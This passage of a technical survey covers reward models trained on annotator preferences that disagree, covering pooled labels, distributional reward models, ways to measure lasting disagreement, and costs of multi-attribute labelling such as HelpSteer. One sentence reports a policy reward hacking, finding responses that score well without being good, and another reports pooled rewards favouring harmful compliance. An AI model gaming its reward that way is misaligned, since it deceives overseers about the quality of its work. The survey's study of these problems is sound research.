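| People in the same group choosing inconsistently | 0.325 | More consistent annotators |
| Not knowing which group is choosing | 0.355 | Information about the annotator |
| Predicting a pooled rate other than 58% | 0 at the best fit, 0.29 if the gap is 2 | More data or better training |

In the example with a, b and c, the average loss rises by about 0.0035 because a single set of rewards can't match the pooled rates, and by about 0.12 because the model doesn't have the group labels. The usual remedies reduce only the first amount. For example, a more flexible model that predicted each comparison directly, without scores, would remove the 0.0035 but leave the 0.12. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula therefore makes little sense if the labels stay anonymous.

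In *MiCRo*, Shen and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. Suppose the annotators belong to K groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and every group supplies at least a fraction ρ of the labels on every prompt. For a single pair, the bound is

loss ≥ 2ρK × Var(p₁, …, p_K) + H

Here p₁ to p_K are the groups' probabilities of choosing the first response, and Var is their variance with every group counted equally. H is the part of the loss due to inconsistency within groups. In the 60/40 example, ρ is 0.4, K is 2 and the variance of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.16, so the bound is 0.256 + 0.325 = 0.581, below the true minimum of 0.680. The bound is loose because the proof replaces every group's share with the smallest one and uses a simpler measure of misfit that is never larger than the exact one.

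Over a whole dataset, the bound is much weaker than it looks. Shen and colleagues average each group's probabilities over pairs of responses before they take the variance, so opposite preferences on different pairs can cancel. If the developer draws both responses independently from the same policy, each group's average probability of choosing the first is exactly one half, and the variance is zero even when the groups disagree strongly. An earlier line in the same proof compares each group with the single model pair by pair, which avoids this problem and is better for estimation. The bound is also zero if any group is absent from some prompts, because ρ is then zero.

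The error that Shen and colleagues call irreducible is so only for a model that can't infer the group from its input. If people who like short answers tend to write "briefly" in their prompts, an ordinary reward model can learn to score short answers higher when that word appears.

### Helpful and harmless labels in one pool

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which the harmlessness half consists mostly of prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour, and the helpfulness half mostly of ordinary requests. A reward model trained on both halves could identify the objective from the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. To hide the objective, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data with the opposite instruction, judging helpfulness data for harmlessness and vice versa. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the original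 annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which Siththaranjan and colleagues describe as close to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

LLaMA-2-7B was fine-tuned into three reward models, one on the helpful labels, one on the harmless labels and one on both sets combined. The test for harm used 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, each with one safe response and one harmful one. The test for helpfulness used the original human labels.

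| Labels used for training | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is worse than the helpful model at judging helpfulness and far worse than the harmless model at avoiding harm. It scores the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases (95% interval roughly 19% to 32%), which shows that pooling can carry a preference for harmful compliance into the reward. Nobody trained a policy on this model, so the figure doesn't predict how often a chatbot would comply.

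Half the labels were synthetic, and the result is evidence about conflicting objectives, not direct evidence about people with different tastes. The relabelling removed clues that a reward model would normally have, so a developer using HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it would probably see less damage. Removing those clues also makes the experiment useful, because the researchers knew exactly what information the pooled model lacked.

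### Confident scores on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on real disagreements between annotators. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where annotators often disagree over length, format or ambiguous prompts, and evaluated it on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For every pair, they recorded the model's predicted probability that an annotator would choose the response it scored higher. If the model's predictions reflected disagreement, this probability would be close to 50% on disputed pairs and higher where annotators agreed.

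For the model trained on majority votes from MultiPref, the average predicted preference probability was 0.798 on disputed pairs and 0.786 on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice. These probabilities imply reward gaps of roughly 1.4 and 1.3, so a policy would have about as much incentive to favour one response where people disagree as where they don't. The average fell to 0.66 on pairs that most annotators called a tie, so the model could partly recognise equally good responses, but it scored disputed pairs like clear wins.

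Majority voting explains only part of this. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual label instead, the model's average confidence fell to 0.663 for disputed pairs and 0.669 for agreed ones, so it still didn't separate the two.

The 60/40 example, in which a split vote produces a small gap, assumes unlimited labels on one pair. A real model has to score pairs it has never seen, and it can give a disputed pair a small gap only if it can predict from the text that people will disagree. If longer responses usually win in the training data, the model will score the longer response higher whether or not the prompt divides people. The pooled rate of 58% is therefore the best case, and a trained model may well be more confident than that.

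The results were less stark for HelpSteer2, where Zhang and colleagues trained another model to predict 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings merged across annotators. The average gap between its predicted ratings for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on disputed ones and 0.86 on ties. Ratings may give a model more information, but a gap of 1.22 on a five-point scale is still a fairly clear preference.

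### Predicting a spread of rewards

One response to all this is to have the reward model output a distribution instead of a number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In the simpler version the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced reward levels, which allows for more than one peak.

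Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons. No single score fits a response that sometimes beats excellent answers and sometimes loses to poor ones, so the model gives it a large spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to calculate, for a whole dataset, the share of the variation in reward that is explained by differences between responses. For the mean-and-spread version, that share was 0.89 on the helpful labels, 0.77 on the harmless labels and 0.53 on the two together. A low share is a sign that the model's input lacks something important.

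The spread can also guard against harmful answers. A helpful but dangerous response, on which the two labelling instructions conflict, has a high mean and a wide spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% point of its distribution, which penalises the spread. On the pooled HH-RLHF labels this gave:

| Reward model | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
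|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, scored by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All of the benefit comes from the cautious scoring. When they scored responses by the mean, both distributional models chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. Even the best distributional model chose it much more often than the model trained only on harmlessness labels, which did so 3.7% of the time.

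Zhang and colleagues tested whether a predicted spread can identify disputed pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
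| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, as in Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The version by Zhang and colleagues does better partly because it uses data that the earlier method ignores, namely ties and the strength of a preference. It treats a difference in reward under 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

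An AUROC of 0.6 or 0.65 is too low to trust the model's prediction on a single pair, but the model can still help a builder choose which prompts to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the rating model to rank prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses, and read the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied with a request and others had refused, and the judge favored the responses that complied every time.

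### Putting the spread on a fixed scale

Under the formula for means and spreads, the model's predictions stay the same if it doubles every mean and every standard deviation. The multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt, as can the constant that a developer can add to ordinary rewards. A spread of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another may therefore not reflect a real difference between the prompts.

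*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, from May 2026, sets the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The paper proves that two thresholds are always enough to set the scale.

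In the paper's experiments, a plain model of means and spreads did about as well as Bradley-Terry, and adding the threshold labels usually helped. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for the plain version and between 78.4% and 82.1% with thresholds. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, however, one of the threshold versions scored 58.2% after the same training, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. The threshold versions also worked better for training a policy. With the plain version, the policy soon began reward hacking, which means finding responses that score well without being good.

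It isn't clear how much of this comes from a better estimate of disagreement. The threshold labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, so the threshold versions learned from a stronger model's quality judgments as well as from the annotators, while the baselines did not. Each response's two labels came from a single quality score, so the fitted spread may partly reflect how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people disagree. A single "gold" reward model scored the trained policies, so the results can't show whether a minority of users did any better.

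A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't distinguish two opposed camps from a broad range of opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible model whose predicted reward distribution can have several peaks. On HelpSteer2, its predictions had several peaks more often for responses that polarised the annotators.

### What a spread can't tell the policy

Even a perfect distribution would not solve the 60/40 problem. It would show that the detailed answer pleases about 60% of people and annoys about 40%, and that the short answer does the reverse, but it would not show which group a particular user belongs to. The model's best prediction of that user's choice is still the detailed answer, with an accuracy of 58%.

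Scoring by the bottom of the distribution doesn't help here either, because it would favour an inoffensive, middling answer that nobody would have picked. That caution makes sense if the spread comes from a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but if it comes from differences in taste, it is better to give each person the answer they like. The spread looks the same in both cases, and inconsistent choices by a single annotator can widen it too.

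Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, that a separate distribution for each response doesn't record whether the same people are unhappy each time. Suppose a policy answers two prompts, and each answer pleases half the users. The same half might be pleased both times, or every user might be pleased once. Most people would consider the second outcome fairer, but the distributions for the two answers are the same in either case.

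Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this matters less when a developer only wants to know how risky one chatbot response is, but it does matter for a user who comes back every day. Their method keeps a set of complete reward functions, each scoring every response from one consistent point of view. On the pooled HH-RLHF labels, the average score across the set favoured the harmful response 17.6% of the time, without any cautious scoring, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.1%. A developer could then use a few of a user's own choices to match that user to one of these functions, which isn't possible with only a spread of scores.

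## Telling lasting differences between people from noise

Matching a user to a reward function only works if the user would make the same choices again. An even split in the labels can't show this, because annotators may be unsure, may belong to two opposed camps, or may see no difference and pick a response only because the form requires one. It makes sense to average more labels if annotators are unsure, and to train a personalised reward model if there are two camps. If most annotators have no preference, the builder should clarify the question or let them skip it.

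### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which labels can separate these cases. They score a choice of the first response as 1, a choice of the second as −1 and no strict preference as 0. On any question, each annotator has an average score m, the average they would reach if they answered many times with no memory of earlier answers. Someone who picks the first response 90% of the time and the second 10% has an m of 0.8. Three quantities then describe a question:

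- The average preference, μ, is the mean of m over all annotators.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m over all annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if half of them always choose the first response and half always choose the second.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is how often a random annotator would decline to name a winner if the form allowed it.

In forced-choice data, annotators with no preference still have to pick, and Saravanan and colleagues assume that they flip a fair coin. The chance that a random label favours the first response is then (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so anonymous labels carry no information about them. Any values that satisfy

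α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

produce exactly the same labels. In the 60/40 example, 58% of labels favour the detailed answer, so μ is 0.16. Persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.974, and the share with no preference anything from 0 to 0.84. Four very different populations would all produce that 58%:

| Population | Two different annotators disagree | An annotator contradicts themselves | τ | α |
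|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the detailed answer 58% of the time | 48.7% | 48.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% choose it nine times in ten, 40% one time in ten | 48.7% | 18.0% | 0.614 | 0 |
| 58% always choose it, 42% never do | 48.7% | 0% | 0.974 | 0 |
| Everyone is indifferent 84% of the time and otherwise prefers it | 48.7% | 48.7% | 0 | 0.84 |

When two populations produce the same labels, any test for telling them apart from those labels alone must be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many labels there are. This limit also applies to distributional reward models, which learn from the same comparisons. It is also generous to assume that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either response. If they tend to pick the longer one, even the average preference becomes unreliable.

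### What repeated questions and a tie option add

Asking some annotators the same question twice makes persistent disagreement measurable. With choices scored as 1 and −1, two labels disagree when their product is −1, so the chance of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. For two different annotators the average product is μ². For one annotator answering twice it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

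disagreement between different annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ/2

In the 60/40 example, two random annotators disagree with probability 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.487. Members of either group contradict themselves with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The difference is 0.307, and persistent disagreement is twice that, or 0.614.

The identity also sets an upper limit on τ. Two annotators drawn at random from a large population can't disagree more than half the time, so if people contradict themselves at a rate s, τ can't exceed 1 − 2s. At the 32% rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, persistent disagreement could average at most 0.36.

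A tie option measures a different quantity, α, which is the share of annotators who choose it. μ is the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second.

| Labels collected | Average preference | Persistent disagreement | Share with no strict preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forced choices | Yes | No | No |
| Forced choices plus repeats by the same annotator | Yes | Yes | No |
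| Choices with a tie option | Yes | No | Yes |
| All of these | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Repeating a comparison isn't enough to distinguish an annotator who wavers between two responses from one who sees no difference and picks at random. Both contradict themselves 48.7% of the time in the table of populations. If researchers offer a tie option but don't repeat comparisons, they can't tell whether the people who chose a response would choose it again.

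Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule for each question: ask for clarification if α is high, personalise if α is low and τ is high, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. They tested the rule on simulated questions of all three types, with both thresholds at 0.15, 512 anonymous labels per question, and up to 64 repeats and 64 labels that allowed ties. With anonymous labels alone, the rule did little better than guessing. With repeats added, it identified the questions that needed personalising but misclassified those that needed clarifying. It reliably identified all three types only when the labels that allowed ties were added too. All the data were simulated under the proofs' assumptions, so the tests confirm the algebra but do not show how real annotators behave.

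Their guarantees for individual questions also require many labels. To classify a single question correctly with 95% confidence, when τ and α are each at least 0.2 from their thresholds, the formulas require about 3,800 repeated pairs, 15,300 anonymous labels and 240 tie-allowing labels. These are worst-case figures, but few preference datasets have more than five labels on any question. A builder can still estimate the average persistent disagreement over a whole dataset. The identity holds for every question, so it also holds for averages over a random sample of questions, and each sampled question needs only one annotator who answers twice and another who answers once.

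To estimate τ, builders should count disagreements between pairs of annotators rather than square the average label. With n labels on a question, the squared average is too high by (1 − μ²)/n in expectation, which makes the estimate of τ too low by the same amount. With five labels in the 60/40 example, the estimate would be about 0.42 instead of 0.614.

The assumption that repeated answers are independent is the most likely to fail. Suppose each annotator has a 58% chance of choosing the detailed answer, so there are no lasting differences between them. If annotators remember half their earlier answers and repeat them, they contradict themselves 24.4% of the time instead of 48.7%. The formula then gives a persistent disagreement of 0.487, which would look like a strong case for personalisation even though the differences are pure noise.

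### Linking an annotator's choices

Persistent disagreement describes how differently people choose, but a builder may also want to know how far apart their rewards are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous labels don't allow a consistent estimate of how much a reward gap varies between people if the model is fitted by minimising an average loss over the data, as nearly all reward models are. The paper also extends the earlier result that pooled labels can't give the ranking by average reward, showing that it holds for any continuous formula linking rewards to choices.

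Knowing that two labels came from the same person is enough to estimate the variance. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict joint choices, such as the chance that one person picks the first response in both of two comparisons. They then give the model the same comparison twice. In the 60/40 example, a person picks the detailed answer both times with probability 0.49, and the detailed answer then the short one with probability 0.09, which sum to the pooled rate of 0.58. The variance of people's choice probabilities is 0.49 − 0.58² = 0.154. This is a quarter of the variance of m, 0.614, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 and m runs from −1 to 1.

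Converting this into a variance of rewards requires an approximation, which is inaccurate when groups are far apart. Here it gives 2.7, while the true variance is 4.6.

This method needs annotator IDs but no repeated questions, because the two training comparisons can come from different prompts. But the builder has to rely on the model's predictions for a question paired with itself, a case that may not appear in the training data. The builder could check those predictions by actually repeating a modest number of questions.

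### Why rankings of three reveal more than pairs

Measuring disagreement on each pair still doesn't show how people rank the whole set of answers. For example, a prompt might have a long, a medium and a short answer. In one population, half the people rank them long, medium, short and the other half short, medium, long. In another, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but the medium answer is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of people in the second. Asking people which of the three is best reveals the difference.

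Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They assume that people's rewards for a set of responses follow a normal distribution and can be correlated, for example because people who like one long answer tend to like another. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise choices. People's choices of the best of three responses determine both, apart from the zero point and scale of the rewards. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) reach a similar conclusion about hidden groups of annotators in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their setting, pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify the groups' preferences, but rankings of three responses can be.

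The practical gain is less clear. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues predicted people's choices between two items from how the same people ranked four others. On simulated data with strong correlations and equal averages, the correlated model was right 79% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices and 50% when trained on pairs. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the best-of-three version usually beat the pairwise version by a few points, but it barely improved on a simple model with no correlations. The correlated and simple models both scored 61% on the largest Netflix set, and they scored 68% and 66% respectively on one sushi set.

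These datasets also contain a fixed catalogue of items that many people rated, whereas nearly every prompt in a preference dataset has new responses. The number of rankings the method needs grows with the square of the number of items. A builder would therefore need a model that can apply correlations from one prompt to another.

Rankings of three have limits of their own. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, describe two populations that no three-way ranking can separate:

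| Population | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| 2 | b, a, c, d | a, b, d, c |

For any three of the four items, both populations produce the same orders equally often. They differ in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d. One person's answers to those two comparisons would therefore distinguish the populations, provided the dataset records that both answers came from the same person. Oh and Shah also prove that several linked comparisons per person are enough to recover the groups, if the groups differ sufficiently and there are not too many of them. If a builder can make only one change, recording annotator IDs therefore looks like a better choice than collecting rankings of three.

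### Labels that may not be preferences at all

All these methods assume that people have stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do, citing sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. In later surveys, the distribution of answers changed dramatically when people could say "I don't know".

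Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in AI training data. They used PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

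Neither figure is a clean measure of self-contradiction. The response text was the same both times in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, so in the other 71 the annotator may have been scoring a real difference. A robustness check in the same paper gives a PRISM rate of 55%, from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations come from prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to differ in how harmful they were, and most of the 240 large gaps are on those prompts.

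The narrower tests are more convincing. In 44 PRISM cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt, with an average gap of 35 points. One annotator gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real preference and 14 to people making up preferences on the spot, such as someone who gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view.

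These shares don't show how common each problem is overall, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The coding is also partly circular, because the researchers judged that people had no preference partly by whether the content seemed to give them a reason to have one.

PluriHarms compared ratings of three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The wording mattered most for a technical request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where 24% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points and one went from 100 to 0. Only 5% changed their score that much for two innocuous questions about Goldman Sachs executives. Most people were fairly consistent, but less so on the difficult questions, where a developer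 might most want to know what people think.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency biases the data as well as adding noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of their sample rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they list 17 reversals when only consistent annotators vote and 11 when only inconsistent ones do, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the percentage.

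This result is weaker than it sounds. The measure of inconsistency compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the spread of random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated questions, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme would look inconsistent. On a theme where every prompt is plainly dangerous, everyone's ratings would be high and close together, which could produce some of the correlation by itself.

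Both datasets use ratings, and a 15-point change in a rating may not alter which of two responses a person prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes an easier task, and that many such judgements probably reflect stable preferences. They didn't train a reward model, so it is still unknown whether filtering would improve one. Their evidence does support checking for stability before paying for personalisation. Age, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so a builder can't screen for it in advance and has to measure it.

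### A collection protocol and its cost

Ghafouri and colleagues work out the cost of a basic check for a task with 10,000 items at $0.50 per label. Five annotators label 2,000 items each and label 5% of them twice, which adds 500 labels and $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each item has only one annotator, so the check measures how often people contradict themselves but not how often they disagree with each other. To use the identity, a builder also needs a second annotator on the same 500 items.

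Five people are too few to represent a population of users, and spreading the work more widely costs little. With 25 annotators, each would label 400 items and repeat 20. The full set of additions might look like this, assuming that ranking three responses costs one and a half times as much as comparing two:

| Addition | What the builder learns | Extra cost on $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A random ID for each annotator, stored with every label | Which choices come from the same person | Almost nothing |
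| 500 questions repeated to the same annotator | How often people contradict themselves | $250 |
| A different annotator on those 500 questions | Persistent disagreement, together with the repeats | $250 |
| Buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" | How many people have no strict preference | No extra labels, but fewer winners |
| A third response to rank on 500 other prompts | How preferences among three responses fit together | $125 |

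The total is $625, or 12.5%. If different annotators disagree 40% of the time and people contradict themselves 25% of the time, this design would estimate persistent disagreement at 0.30, with a margin of about 0.12 either way. That is precise enough to tell a dataset with substantial lasting differences from one with almost none, but not to judge individual annotators. Over 20 repeats, someone who truly contradicts themselves 25% of the time could easily show a rate of 10% or 40%, so a high rate is a reason to review that person's answers rather than delete them.

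The builder should choose the 500 questions at random before seeing any labels. Picking questions because annotators have already disagreed on them would inflate the disagreement between people, and therefore the estimate of τ.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and showing the repeat in a different session if possible. Twenty seems too few for a memorable prompt, so a gap of several days is safer. The order of the two responses should also be random each time. Otherwise, an annotator who always picks the response on the left will seem to have a firm preference.

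The tie button adds less to the real cost of labelling than the number of extra labels suggests. If annotators use it on 20% of pairs, a builder who wants 10,000 winners has to buy 12,500 labels, but most of the missing winners would have been coin flips, and a reward model can learn from ties too. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to learn from ties. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" are worthwhile because α combines the two, and frequent use of "can't judge" may mean that the question is unclear.

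A builder can also combine ties with repeated labels by scoring the two choices as 1 and −1 and a tie as 0. Persistent disagreement is then the average product of one annotator's two scores minus the average product of two different annotators' scores.

Repeating a question word for word won't detect people who react to its wording, since they will react the same way twice. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording 10–15% of items, which they estimate takes two to four hours of skilled work per 1,000 reworded pairs. They estimate that this level of checking adds 15–25% overhead, although their worked example comes to 7–10%.

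Even a high, well-measured τ doesn't prove that people want different things, because annotators may be interpreting a word like "helpful" differently. To check for this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. They include the interviews only in their most expensive tier, which adds at least 50% to the cost, but a builder could do them without the rest of that tier.

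## Collecting separate labels for each objective, and what it costs

When interviews show that annotators understand "helpful" in different ways, a builder can replace one broad question with several narrow ones. Two people who can't agree on which answer is better may still agree that one is more accurate and the other is shorter. An objective-labelled dataset has a separate label for each quality. It costs more than a dataset with one label per pair, by an amount that depends on how the builder collects the labels.

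### From a list of objectives to a finished dataset

One sensible way to choose objectives is to look at what existing models get wrong. Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) did this for *HelpSteer*, using models trained on Open Assistant, a volunteer-built dataset with ratings for quality, creativity and humour. The models' answers were sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy, so the team collected ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, along with overall helpfulness. Creativity and humour looked less useful because their correlations with overall quality in Open Assistant were only 0.34 and −0.10.

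HelpSteer2, the 2024 successor, has the same five attributes, each rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, a higher rating is better. Complexity and verbosity only describe the response. A complexity of 0 means a child could follow the language, and a 4 means an expert could have written it. Someone who likes short answers and someone who likes long ones can give the same verbosity rating. This is much of the appeal of separate labels, although the ratings don't show which length each person preferred.

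The guidelines need more detail than the attribute names suggest. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues described every level of every scale. They defined verbosity relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe, recorded how confident they were, and ticked boxes for specific faults such as contradictions or missing information. They skipped tasks that contained personal information or required coding skills.

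For the original HelpSteer, about 200 annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and one annotator rated each response. HelpSteer2 had at least three people rate each response and needed about 1,000 annotators. The team also cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to reduce the mental load. Each annotator rated both responses one after the other so that the scores would be better calibrated.

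If the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the sample. Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two. Reviewers at Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators, then checked each annotation at least twice. About half of all annotations were excluded, and the final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

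Two of the filtering rules account for less than half of that loss. Keeping the closest three annotations out of an average of 3.41 leaves 88% of them, and then dropping the 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed widely leaves 79%. Most of the other exclusions presumably came from the reviews and from removing annotators the vendor distrusted. If three annotations were kept for each response, NVIDIA paid for roughly six.

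The extra spending probably helped. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each dataset, it scored 88.8% on RewardBench with HelpSteer2 and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which has more responses. The responses in HelpSteer2 also came from stronger and more varied models, so the improvement can't all be due to better labelling.

### Agreement on each attribute

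Agreement rose for all five attributes, but it ended at very different levels. The figures are quadratically weighted kappa:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and quality checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

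The low kappa for coherence in this table mostly shows that the label no longer distinguished between responses, not that people can't judge coherence. Kappa depends partly on how much the responses vary, and nearly all of them were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. When most ratings are 3 or 4, two annotators can differ by only a point and still have a kappa little better than chance. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that two annotators typically differed by a little under one point on every attribute.

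The last row also shows the effect of filtering only on helpfulness. This raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. A builder who wants equally clean labels for every objective would have to filter on each one. If five filters each removed 10% of samples independently at random, together they would remove 41%.

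### What the extra ratings added

Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2. If the final scores are whole numbers, the published averages and standard deviations imply that at least four in five responses have the same score on both. Part of the overlap comes from the guidelines, which reserve the top correctness rating for a response that fully completes the task and leaves out no necessary details. Such a response is almost certain to be helpful. The same person also rated both attributes in one sitting, so a good impression on one can easily affect the rating of the other.

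The original HelpSteer had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report that the four specific attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it explains 72.7% by itself. Coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only 0.3 percentage points, though they might still be useful for controlling a model's style.

HelpSteer2-Preference, a later NVIDIA paper by Wang and colleagues, also casts doubt on the extra ratings. Its best rating-based reward model used only the helpfulness ratings and scored about 93% on RewardBench, as did its best model trained on direct comparisons. For a single all-purpose reward model, the other four ratings seem to have been unnecessary. But RewardBench has only one winner per pair, so it can't show whether those ratings would help serve people with different tastes.

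A pilot could have exposed the duplication cheaply. With 200 rated responses, a correlation of 0.943 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.93 to 0.96, which is precise enough to justify dropping or rewriting a question. Before doing either, the builder should look at the responses on which the two ratings differ. If these are mostly confidently stated falsehoods that annotators rated as helpful, a separate correctness label may be worth paying for even at a very high correlation.

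The 2025 successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has no attribute ratings. Wang and colleagues asked annotators for one overall preference between two responses and a written reason of 10 to 50 words. They spent the money on expertise instead, requiring science degrees for the science questions and software work experience for the code. The reasons contain some information about objectives, but annotators mention whatever comes to mind, so the responses may differ in accuracy even if the annotator doesn't mention it.

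Going back to one question also had a drawback. For code, annotators were instructed to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code labels scored 54.8% on the coding problems in JudgeBench, where only correctness matters and guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on the science labels scored 66.7% on the same problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style criteria caused the poor result. If so, a separate correctness label would have been useful for coding tasks, where well-styled code can be incorrect.

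### Whether narrow questions get more consistent answers

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared asking annotators about helpfulness and harmlessness separately with asking for a single overall preference. When the questions were separate, annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The researchers collected the overall preferences on responses from the first round of the project.

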